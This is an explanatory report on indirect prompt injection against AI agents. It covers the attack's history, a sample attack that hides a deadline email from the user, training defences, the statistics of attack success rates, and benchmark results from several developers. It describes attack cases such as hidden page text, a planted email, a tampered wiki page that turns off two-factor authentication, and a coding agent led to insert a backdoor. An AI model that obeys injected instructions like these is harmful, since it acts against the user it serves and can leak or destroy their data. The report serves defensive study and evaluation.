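# Whether more capable or more injection-resistant AI models can still be hijacked by indirect prompt injection

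## What is indirect prompt injection, and what would resisting it mean?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that read outside material while working for a user. The attacker needs no direct access to the system. They put instructions in a web page, an email, a shared document or a comment in a code repository, and someone else's AI assistant later reads them during an ordinary task. If the assistant follows them, the attacker can use its abilities, such as searching an inbox, sending a message or changing a file. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI classes the technique as social engineering, a category that includes phishing emails.

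The companies that build these assistants train their models to resist such attacks and report that newer models resist them better, but they do not say they have solved the problem. Fortune (December 2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### How an agent reads

An agent is a language model that works in steps towards a task, using tools such as file access, a browser or a command line. In the cycle that Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a person sets a goal, and the system splits it into smaller jobs, carries them out with tools, observes the results and revises its plan, repeating until it finishes or meets a stopping condition. People check on the agent much less often than it acts, so it may send a mistaken email before anyone reviews it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person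 reads it and relies on it.

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which tokens come next. The software around the model builds that sequence. The system message comes first, containing the application developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and the user's request follows. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a request to fetch the latest emails, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes this loop, which repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

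The developer's rules, the user's wishes and a stranger's email all reach the model in one stream, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that special tokens label each part of the stream, so the model can tell a system message from a user's message or a tool's output. But these labels are just more input, and the model can still act on text labelled as coming from a source it shouldn't obey. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says, in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

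### From a translation trick to a planted email

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to print something else. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a poorly written program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so hostile input becomes part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Willison hoped language models could likewise take instructions separately from the material to work on. In an April 2023 update to the post, he called this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

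Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied the attack more systematically that November in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They found that simple handwritten inputs could make GPT-3 drop its assigned task for the attacker's (goal hijacking) or reveal the developer's instructions (prompt leaking). Their attacker was a malicious user typing into the application.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone other than the user. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, through a browser sidebar that let it read whatever page the user had open. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors could steer the chatbot. In one session, it got a researcher playing the user to reveal a name, then put the name in a link and urged the researcher to follow it. In a mock email assistant, a planted message got the model to forward that message to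 the contacts in the address book. Injections against code-completion tools worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs. These tests showed that the attack was possible but gave little idea of how often it would succeed.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that the people it works for did not authorise. In direct injection, the user types that text into the conversation, as when a customer tries to get a company's sales chatbot to break the company's rules. In indirect injection, a third party places the text in material that the model reads during its task. But *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines prompt injection as user input that overrides a developer's instructions, which covers only the direct kind.

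In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an output that the model's training forbids. *The Prompt Report* distinguishes this from prompt injection because a jailbreak need not override a developer's instruction. The difference matters for defence. A jailbreaker asks for something the model should refuse to anyone, so the request itself can reveal the attack. But an injected instruction may be harmless in itself, and wrong to follow only because it didn't come from the user.

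### One email, four stages

An attack may need only a passage of text in an email. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. In one scenario from their paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns several messages, including one about a critical deadline and another that looks like marketing. The marketing-like message contains instructions to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the assistant does both and gives the user a normal-looking summary.

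Four things have to happen before anyone suffers:

1. **The model reads the text.** The mail tool has to return the hostile message, and no filter may strip it out on the way.
2. **The model follows it.** A resistant model would summarise the marketing email like any other, perhaps mentioning that it contained an odd instruction, and would still report the deadline.
3. **The agent has the access to act.** If the developer gave the assistant permission to read mail but not to alter it, it cannot mark anything as read.
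4. **The action causes harm.** The user misses the deadline, unless a colleague's reminder or a calendar entry gets there first.

The third stage is a weaker barrier than it looks, because the attack can work through the assistant's answer alone. Leaving a message out of a summary takes no special permission, so read-only access would stop half of this attack but not the omission, which is the more damaging half.

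The fourth stage depends heavily on whether the user notices the attack. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to see only the final answer. They add that most products keep a log of the agent's actions, but the logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice. Their competition therefore usually required an attack to reach its goal and leave no sign of itself in the final answer.

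### Why a model cannot ignore everything it reads

A model could resist injection by following only instructions that come from the developer or the user. This rule works for tasks such as summarising or translating a text, where the model never needs to obey instructions in the text, and Wallace and colleagues trained their model on that assumption. They rejected the rule as a general policy because a model that never followed instructions in lower-ranked inputs would be safe from injection but would lose much of its ability to follow instructions.

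The difficulty is greater for agents, because people often ask them to act on documents. A user might forward a colleague's email and tell the assistant to deal with it, or a programmer might ask for a new feature in a project whose README file explains how to write and test the code. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, tool outputs have no authority by default, but a user can delegate authority to them, even without saying so. A coding assistant should therefore follow the README, because the programmer expects it to. In other cases, the Spec says the model should use judgement. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask first when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. It should also consider the source, trusting an instruction file in the project's own folder more than a stray text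 file among the downloads, and giving a random web page no trust.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, similarly says that the model should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information to weigh. The model should decide what to do about them based on guidance from the people it works for.

In a difficult example from OpenAI, a user tells the assistant to carry out the new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An intruder has added steps among the genuine ones to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The user delegated authority to that page, so checking only where the instructions came from would let all of them through. Authorisation depends on what the user meant, which a source label can't establish. The model has to notice that the added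 steps make no sense for an IT department, and stop to check with the user.

### Training a model to resist

Developers mostly combine two methods. One teaches the model to rank instructions by source, and the other exposes it to attacks during training.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with the first training-based response to the problem. They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above third-party content, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For instructions that agree, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to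 answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To get realistic injections for web browsing, they trained a second model to write them, rewarding it whenever it confused the first. The finished model was more resistant on every test they ran, including tests with jailbreaks, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests.

That side effect has shaped later work, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on resistance. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a set of deliberately simple training exercises. For example, a trusted message might say to answer only yes or no, while a less trusted message is written to get a different kind of answer. A short program checks the result, replacing a judge model that could make mistakes. A version of GPT-5 Mini trained this way did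 better on two prompt-injection tests and kept its scores in science and mathematics. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", but the same list shows the model's preference score falling from 0.46 to 0.40 and its win rate in chat against o1, an older model, falling from 0.71 to 0.66. The training may not have reduced the model's knowledge, but it does seem to have lowered the quality of its answers somewhat.

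Training on attack examples gives a model practice at resisting them. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and declining to comply. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new attacks on its browser agent, so that the company can fix the weaknesses they expose. The attacker learns from its own successes and failures.

Both methods change how likely a model is to follow a bad instruction, but neither strictly separates instructions from data. The NCSC describes such training as an attempt to add that distinction to a technology that does not inherently make it. Attackers have also moved from crude commands to disregard earlier instructions to messages that read like office correspondence, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Outside researchers reported one such email in 2025. It posed as a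 follow-up about a restructuring and told the assistant that it had full authorisation to process employee data, and it worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. To spot an email like that, a model has to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

### A resistant model and a safe deployment

A resistant model seldom follows injected instructions. This resistance concerns only the second stage. A deployment is safe if the damage stays tolerable even when the model does follow injected instructions. That depends as much on what the agent can read, what it can do and who checks its actions as on the model's resistance.

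OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employee will sometimes believe them, so the company caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. Similarly, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous when misused. ChatGPT has a safeguard aimed at the capability. When the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This works even if the model has been fooled. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

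The harm an injection can do depends on what the model can access and do, as well as on how easily it is fooled. An easily fooled model that summarises public web pages, with no private data and no way to send anything out, gives an attacker little beyond a bad summary. A much more resistant model with access to a company's files and a command line could do great damage if an attack succeeds even once.

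In this report, an agent is exploitable if an attacker with realistic means can use it to reach a harmful goal at least sometimes. Realistic means include control over some text that the agent is likely to read, knowledge that anyone could gain by using the same product, and the patience to try more than once. They do not include access to the developer's instructions or to the user's side of the conversation. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran gave attackers more help than this, because they saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as a forecast of real-world attacks. In one respect, the competition made attacks harder than they would be in practice, because an attacker could not adapt over several turns to what the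 agent did.

"At least sometimes" is a deliberately low bar. Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks still succeeded against its browser agent, and called this a "meaningful risk". The risk such a figure represents depends on what the testers counted as an attack and how many tries an attacker gets.

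## How is resistance measured, and what does a score say?

Testers measure resistance by staging attacks on a model and usually report the percentage that succeed, called the attack success rate. A lower rate means a more resistant model. But testers differ over what counts as an attack and as a success, so two tests of the same model can give very different rates.

### Running a single test

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. In one task, which *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reproduces, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill whose details are in a text file. The testers choose a goal for the attacker, such as a transfer to another account, and put an instruction in the file to bring it about. The agent reads the file and carries on until it finishes, then a short program checks the simulated bank. The attack succeeded if the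 attacker's transfer is there.

Other tests also have a user task, a place for the injection, a goal for the attacker, a number of attempts and a judge, and each affects the score. The user's wording matters a good deal. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks and tested them on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On banking tasks, 66.7% of attacks succeeded when the user left the choice of action most open, compared with 13.9% when the user specified everything.

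The attacker's goal also affects the score. AgentDojo uses goals unrelated to the user's task, whereas Dziemian and colleagues chose goals close to it. For example, an attack might tell a coding agent that is fixing a bug to add a backdoor. A model should be able to spot an unrelated bank transfer more easily than one bad edit among many good ones.

Testers also decide what the attacker knows. Attackers in that competition could see the conversation, the target action and which tools the agent had already used, but not the full tool descriptions. They could also try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the text before asking for a verdict. A static test uses attacks that nobody has adapted to the model and that may be older than it.

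### The judge

A program can check an agent's actions reliably, because a payment was either sent or not. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts this as an advantage of AgentDojo over tests graded by a language model. But the check counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, so an agent that sends the payment with one detail wrong counts as having resisted. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, criticises such yes-or-no checks as too coarse and recommends examining the agent's whole sequence of actions.

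A simple program also can't determine whether a written answer would mislead the user, so testers use a second language model to grade the answer. Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to pass both kinds of test in 32 of their 41 scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a grading model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it concealed the attack.

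This double requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also satisfied the grader, which gives the organisers' reported 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 24% of the harmful actions satisfied the grader, so its reported 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times the published figure. In most of those cases, though, the answer gave the user some chance of noticing.

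Judges also make mistakes, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these distort a score. They write about jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same for injections. If *a* is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches × *a*) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − *a*)).

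In one example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one system scores 60% and the other 46%. False positives matter most when true rates are low. If a judge catches every successful attack but also counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a model with a true rate of 0.2% will score about 1.2%, and most of the recorded successes will be errors.

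Anthropic used a smaller Claude model to grade Claude Opus 4.5's browser test, and warned in the system card that the grader might count some failed attacks as successes. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic switched to grading with a program.

### Three ways to count the same successes

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, and 20 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, here 1%. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is 5% if all 20 successes fell in one scenario and 100% if every scenario had exactly one.

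Success within *k* attempts is the probability that an attacker who gets *k* tries succeeds at least once. The scenario-level rate in the example estimates this for *k* = 100. With ten attempts per scenario, the rate would probably have been lower, so a scenario-level rate means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

The gap is just as wide in real tests. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (35%). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which about 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded (3.4%), yet attacks succeeded at least once against every model on every target behaviour.

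The attempt-level rate is better for estimating how many hostile emails would get through, provided they resemble the test attacks. If an attacker can keep trying against the same target, the rate of success within *k* attempts better reflects a company's risk.

Mixing these measures produces false comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that a new jailbreak method beat an older one, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The older method was given one response per harmful request, while the new one was given 392 and counted as successful if any of them worked. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

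### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

That last figure comes from a short formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark provide a test of this formula. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark by selecting attacks from the earlier competition that had worked against several models. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) lists the values from a chart of the results that Anthropic published. The table compares these values with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate.

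| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts: reported | 10 attempts: predicted | 100 attempts: reported | 100 attempts: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99% |

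For all five models, the reported rate rises more slowly than predicted. The most likely reason is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. The formula applies to one scenario with one value of *p*, while the 4.7% is an average over many scenarios. In easy scenarios, the attack succeeds within the first few attempts, so further attempts there add nothing to the score and only the hard scenarios can still raise it.

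The Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly match a simple mixture in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. Other mixtures might fit these three figures equally well, and an attack might still succeed on the five-hundredth attempt in some of that 37%. Using similar attacks would also make the rate rise more slowly, because a model that resists one variant of a trick will probably resist the next.

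Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on jailbreaks of leading models. Success on each harmful request followed the formula, but the average over 159 requests usually rose much more slowly, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. The exception was a small Llama model, whose average rose faster because every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, leaving no very hard ones.

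A one-attempt score isn't enough to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of being hijacked on each attempt in every scenario, while another is always hijacked in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. Both score 1% at one attempt. With 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeds in about 63% of scenarios against the first model and only 1% against the second.

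Rankings can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two jailbreak methods against GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse with one attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. They also showed that testers can forecast the effect of many attempts by estimating how difficulty varies across the test items. From 100 attempts per item, their method predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

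The 63% for Opus 4.5 most likely comes from a test that combined indirect injections with direct injections and jailbreaks. The Opus 4.5 system card has one chart for that combined test and another for indirect attacks alone. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts on indirect attacks alone, after correcting errors in the benchmark's grading. Those corrections may account for part of the difference between the two rates.

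Current scores are much lower. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection, attackers had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15.

### What zero successes show

Attacks on a model may have a true success rate above zero even if none succeeds in a test. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If *p* were any higher, the chance of at least one success would exceed 95%, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit. This limit is about 3% after 100 failed attacks and about 0.3% after 1,000.

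The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. By the 3/*n* rule, the true attack success rate in similar scenarios could be as high as 2.3%. Attempts within a scenario share the same page and task, so they are not independent, and counting each one in *n* would make this upper limit too low.

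A test can have very few scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports a 0% attack success rate on computer use, even when the attacker had 200 attempts, with the model in a mode that lets it reason at length before acting. All the 200-attempt percentages in that table are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had only 14 attack goals. With no successes on 14 goals, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 20%.

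The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the attacks in the test are a fair sample of those the agent will meet. It accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for a stronger attacker. When Anthropic and Gray Swan later tested computer use with a stronger attacker, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 in the same mode, again within 200 attempts, was 78.6%.

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent today

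AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel booking and the workplace chat service Slack. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairings of a user task with an attacker goal in AgentDojo. The simulated workplaces respond to whatever the agent does, but researchers often run them with attacks from fixed templates, which makes the test static. InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues published in 2024, delivers its attacks through the output of third-party tools and sorts them by type of harm. Dziemian and colleagues note that neither benchmark covers coding or computer use, and neither is regularly updated.

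Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it. Developers use it less. VentureBeat's 2026 comparison of four large developers' safety documents lists AgentDojo as the injection test for Meta only, and doesn't list InjecAgent for any of them.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are much less effective than they used to be. *AutoDojo* reports that the static attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, with no added defenses. A score in that range shows that a model can resist well-known attacks, which its developer may have trained it on. AgentDojo is now more useful for testing new attacks, which is how *AutoDojo* uses it.

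Even two AgentDojo scores may measure different things. *SecOPD* used one attack template on the benchmark's pairs of user task and attacker goal. *Render Before Reading* used several templates on 130 pairs and counted an attack on a pair as successful if any template worked. The same model would tend to look weaker under the second method because each pair gets more attempts.

### Low scores without resistance

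A model's score can change greatly depending on which attacks are used. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model, and ran them against all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was hijacked in 8.5% of attempts during the competition, but in 45% of attempts with the collected attacks. Results also depended on which model an attack had already beaten. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5, while those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A test using only attacks that had succeeded against weak models would therefore give any strong model a good score.

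A model can also avoid an attack by doing nothing. When *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo with the default instructions, no attack succeeded, but in the run logs the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. That instruction makes the test more informative about injection, but less like a product in which the agent can ask. Pausing to ask protects a user who would spot a suspicious payment, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise an injection.

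Technical limits can have the same effect. If a run reaches its maximum length before the agent takes the harmful action, an automatic check will find no harm and record a failed attack. *SecOPD* limited runs to 32,768 tokens for the final defended models, but to 16,384 for the undefended model and an older defence. If the shorter limit stopped any attacks, it made the undefended model look safer than it was.

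An agent can avoid an attack by never reaching the page that contains it. Suppose testers plant injections on 100 web pages. A capable agent opens 90 of them and follows nine injections, while a less capable one opens 20 and follows four. The less capable agent has the better score if testers count all the planted injections (4% against 9%), but the worse one if they count only those each agent saw (20% against 10%). Anthropic's browser test counts only the injections the model viewed, because models navigate websites differently. This separates resistance from poor navigation, but a company that wants to know how often an agent will cause harm would need both figures.

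### Why task success belongs beside the score

An agent that refused every task would get a perfect score for resistance, so AgentDojo measures three things: how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it completes the task under attack, and how often it carries out the attacker's goal. The last two rates can both be high because an agent can pay the user's bill and make the attacker's transfer in the same run.

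*AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard that stopped an attack but made the agent much less useful. The static attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it. But the filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Most of what an office agent reads is harmless, so few users would accept that loss for this protection.

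A defence can either reduce or increase the share of tasks an agent completes under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 61% of user tasks while under attack with no defence. An injection detector cut this to 32%. Repeating the user's request to the model instead raised it to 70%, probably because the reminder kept the agent on its task.

Task success under attack also has a flaw in AgentDojo. In the bill example, the planted instruction replaced the payment details the agent needed, so even an agent that resisted the attack could not have paid the bill. The measure counts this fault in the test as a failure of the model or its defence.

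Developers face the same trade-off when they adjust a product. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the safeguards on its browser agent with a new set that raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use. In tests with ten attempts per scenario, the share of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 0.26% to 0.77%, or from one scenario to three out of 389. An increase of two scenarios could easily be chance, while users would notice the drop in false alarms every day.

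## How much have newer models improved in their developers' tests?

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, and they show a large improvement. In its tests of coding, computer use and browsing, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) followed injected instructions roughly nine to thirteen times less often than Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. But six weeks later, a stronger automated attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 91% of its attempts on the same coding scenarios. Both results come from the system cards (reports on tests and risks) that Anthropic publishes with each model.

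### The Gray Swan benchmark of early 2026

The fullest comparison between developers comes from an indirect injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with several model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 uses this benchmark instead of the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which no longer distinguished between Claude models because they had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

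Gray Swan added 28 new scenarios to the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. Each gives an agent a realistic job in coding, computer use or tool calls. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do something harmful that can't be undone, such as sending out private data, destroying files, compromising a system or making a payment the user never intended. Competitors wrote attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well against several models. The benchmark replays these attacks against each new model, so it is a static test, but with unusually strong attacks.

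The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. That chance was 0.5% with one attempt and 5.5% with 15 against Opus 4.8, and 0.2% and 2.0% against Opus 5. As on the older benchmark, the 15-attempt rates are lower than they would be if attempts were independent (about 7% and 3%), so a few weak scenarios probably account for most of the successes.

Other developers' models did much worse. Attacks on the best of them, Meta's Muse Spark, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. The rate was 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol barely improved on this test. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5.

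Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, while the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with filters. Any filters would have helped the other models, so filters can't explain Claude's lead.

### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

The same card has separate tests for three kinds of agent work. For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade is a set of AI agents that write injections, observe how the target responds and improve their attacks through search and reinforcement learning (learning from trial and error), with some human guidance. For coding, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier models, then used it to attack the newer models in the same scenarios. For computer use, Gray Swan tuned Shade directly on the 14 test scenarios. In both tests, Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

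Anthropic built the browsing test itself. It has 129 simulated web environments that the models never saw in training. The attacks come from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and the attacker gets ten attempts in each environment. Anthropic chose environments where the model always sees the attack, and a program checks whether the injection worked.

The table gives the results with extended thinking, the mode in which a model reasons at length before it acts, and without safeguards.

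| Kind of work | Attempts | Successful attempts, Opus 4.8 | Successful attempts, Opus 5 | Scenarios broken, Opus 4.8 | Scenarios broken, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 2,800 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 1,290 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The card also has results labelled "without thinking", but these are wrong for the newest models. Gray Swan later found that a change in default settings had left thinking on in its coding and computer-use tests.

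In coding, Shade succeeded in only 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 but still broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, because one success in 200 attempts is enough to break a scenario. It had about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, an average of three or four in each broken scenario.

Against Opus 4.8, Shade had about 560 successes in 23 scenarios, an average of roughly 24 each. So the gain in coding came mostly from attacks working less often in the scenarios Shade could break, while the number of those scenarios fell by less than half. This helps a lot against an attacker who gets one or two attempts, but much less against one who can make 200.

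The browsing tests show the reverse. At least one attack worked against Opus 5 in 11 environments, down from 81 for Opus 4.8. But in those 11, an attack still worked in about four attempts out of ten, compared with five out of ten for Opus 4.8.

In the computer-use tests, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 came in one of the 14 scenarios, while attacks on the other model succeeded in seven. Fourteen scenarios is a small sample, but if the two models were equally resistant, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

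Progress varied among the new Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. In the browsing test, however, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, only slightly less often than on Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in coding (0.31% succeeded) and browsing (0.93%), but worse in computer use (2.25%) and on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time.

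### Fable 5.1 and a harder benchmark

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 along with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Their *System Card* (2026) uses an enlarged version of the Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
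| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Fable 5 went from 2.8% in July, according to The Decoder, to 6.5%. The test had changed by then. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks from its newer competitions, and Anthropic had begun to require outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers switched on. These classifiers screen requests for dangerous material, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and a successful attack on Opus 4.8 counts against the newer model.

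The newer attacks probably account for at least part of the rise. Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5% on the July version, so a mixture of answers from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would most likely have scored between 2.8% and 5.5% on the old attacks, below Fable 5's 6.5%. Anthropic also found that attacks on Fable 5 worked slightly less often when Opus 4.8 answered (1.13%) than when Fable 5 did (1.43%).

Fable 5.1's own score is based on very few successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in four of the 5,471 runs it handled itself and in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 took over. Most of the successes were in computer use, where an attacker had a 4.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

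### One set of coding scenarios, two attackers

In the coding test, the results for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect its fallback, Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests. Gray Swan's original Shade attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and broke 31 of the 40 scenarios, which makes Fable 5.1 look far less resistant than Opus 5 was in July. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

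Those 369 requests are weak evidence that Fable 5.1 resists injection well. By the 3/*n* rule, zero successes in 369 independent attempts would still allow a true success rate of up to about 0.8%. The requests also aren't a random sample. The classifier let them through because they didn't look like hacking, so their injections may have been milder than the rest.

The fallback also explains why Opus 5 looked worse in September, when Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 scenarios. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of those requests. Combining the two models' July rates in that proportion gives about 4.2%, which is higher than the September rate, so the September result is not evidence that Opus 5 itself had become easier to attack.

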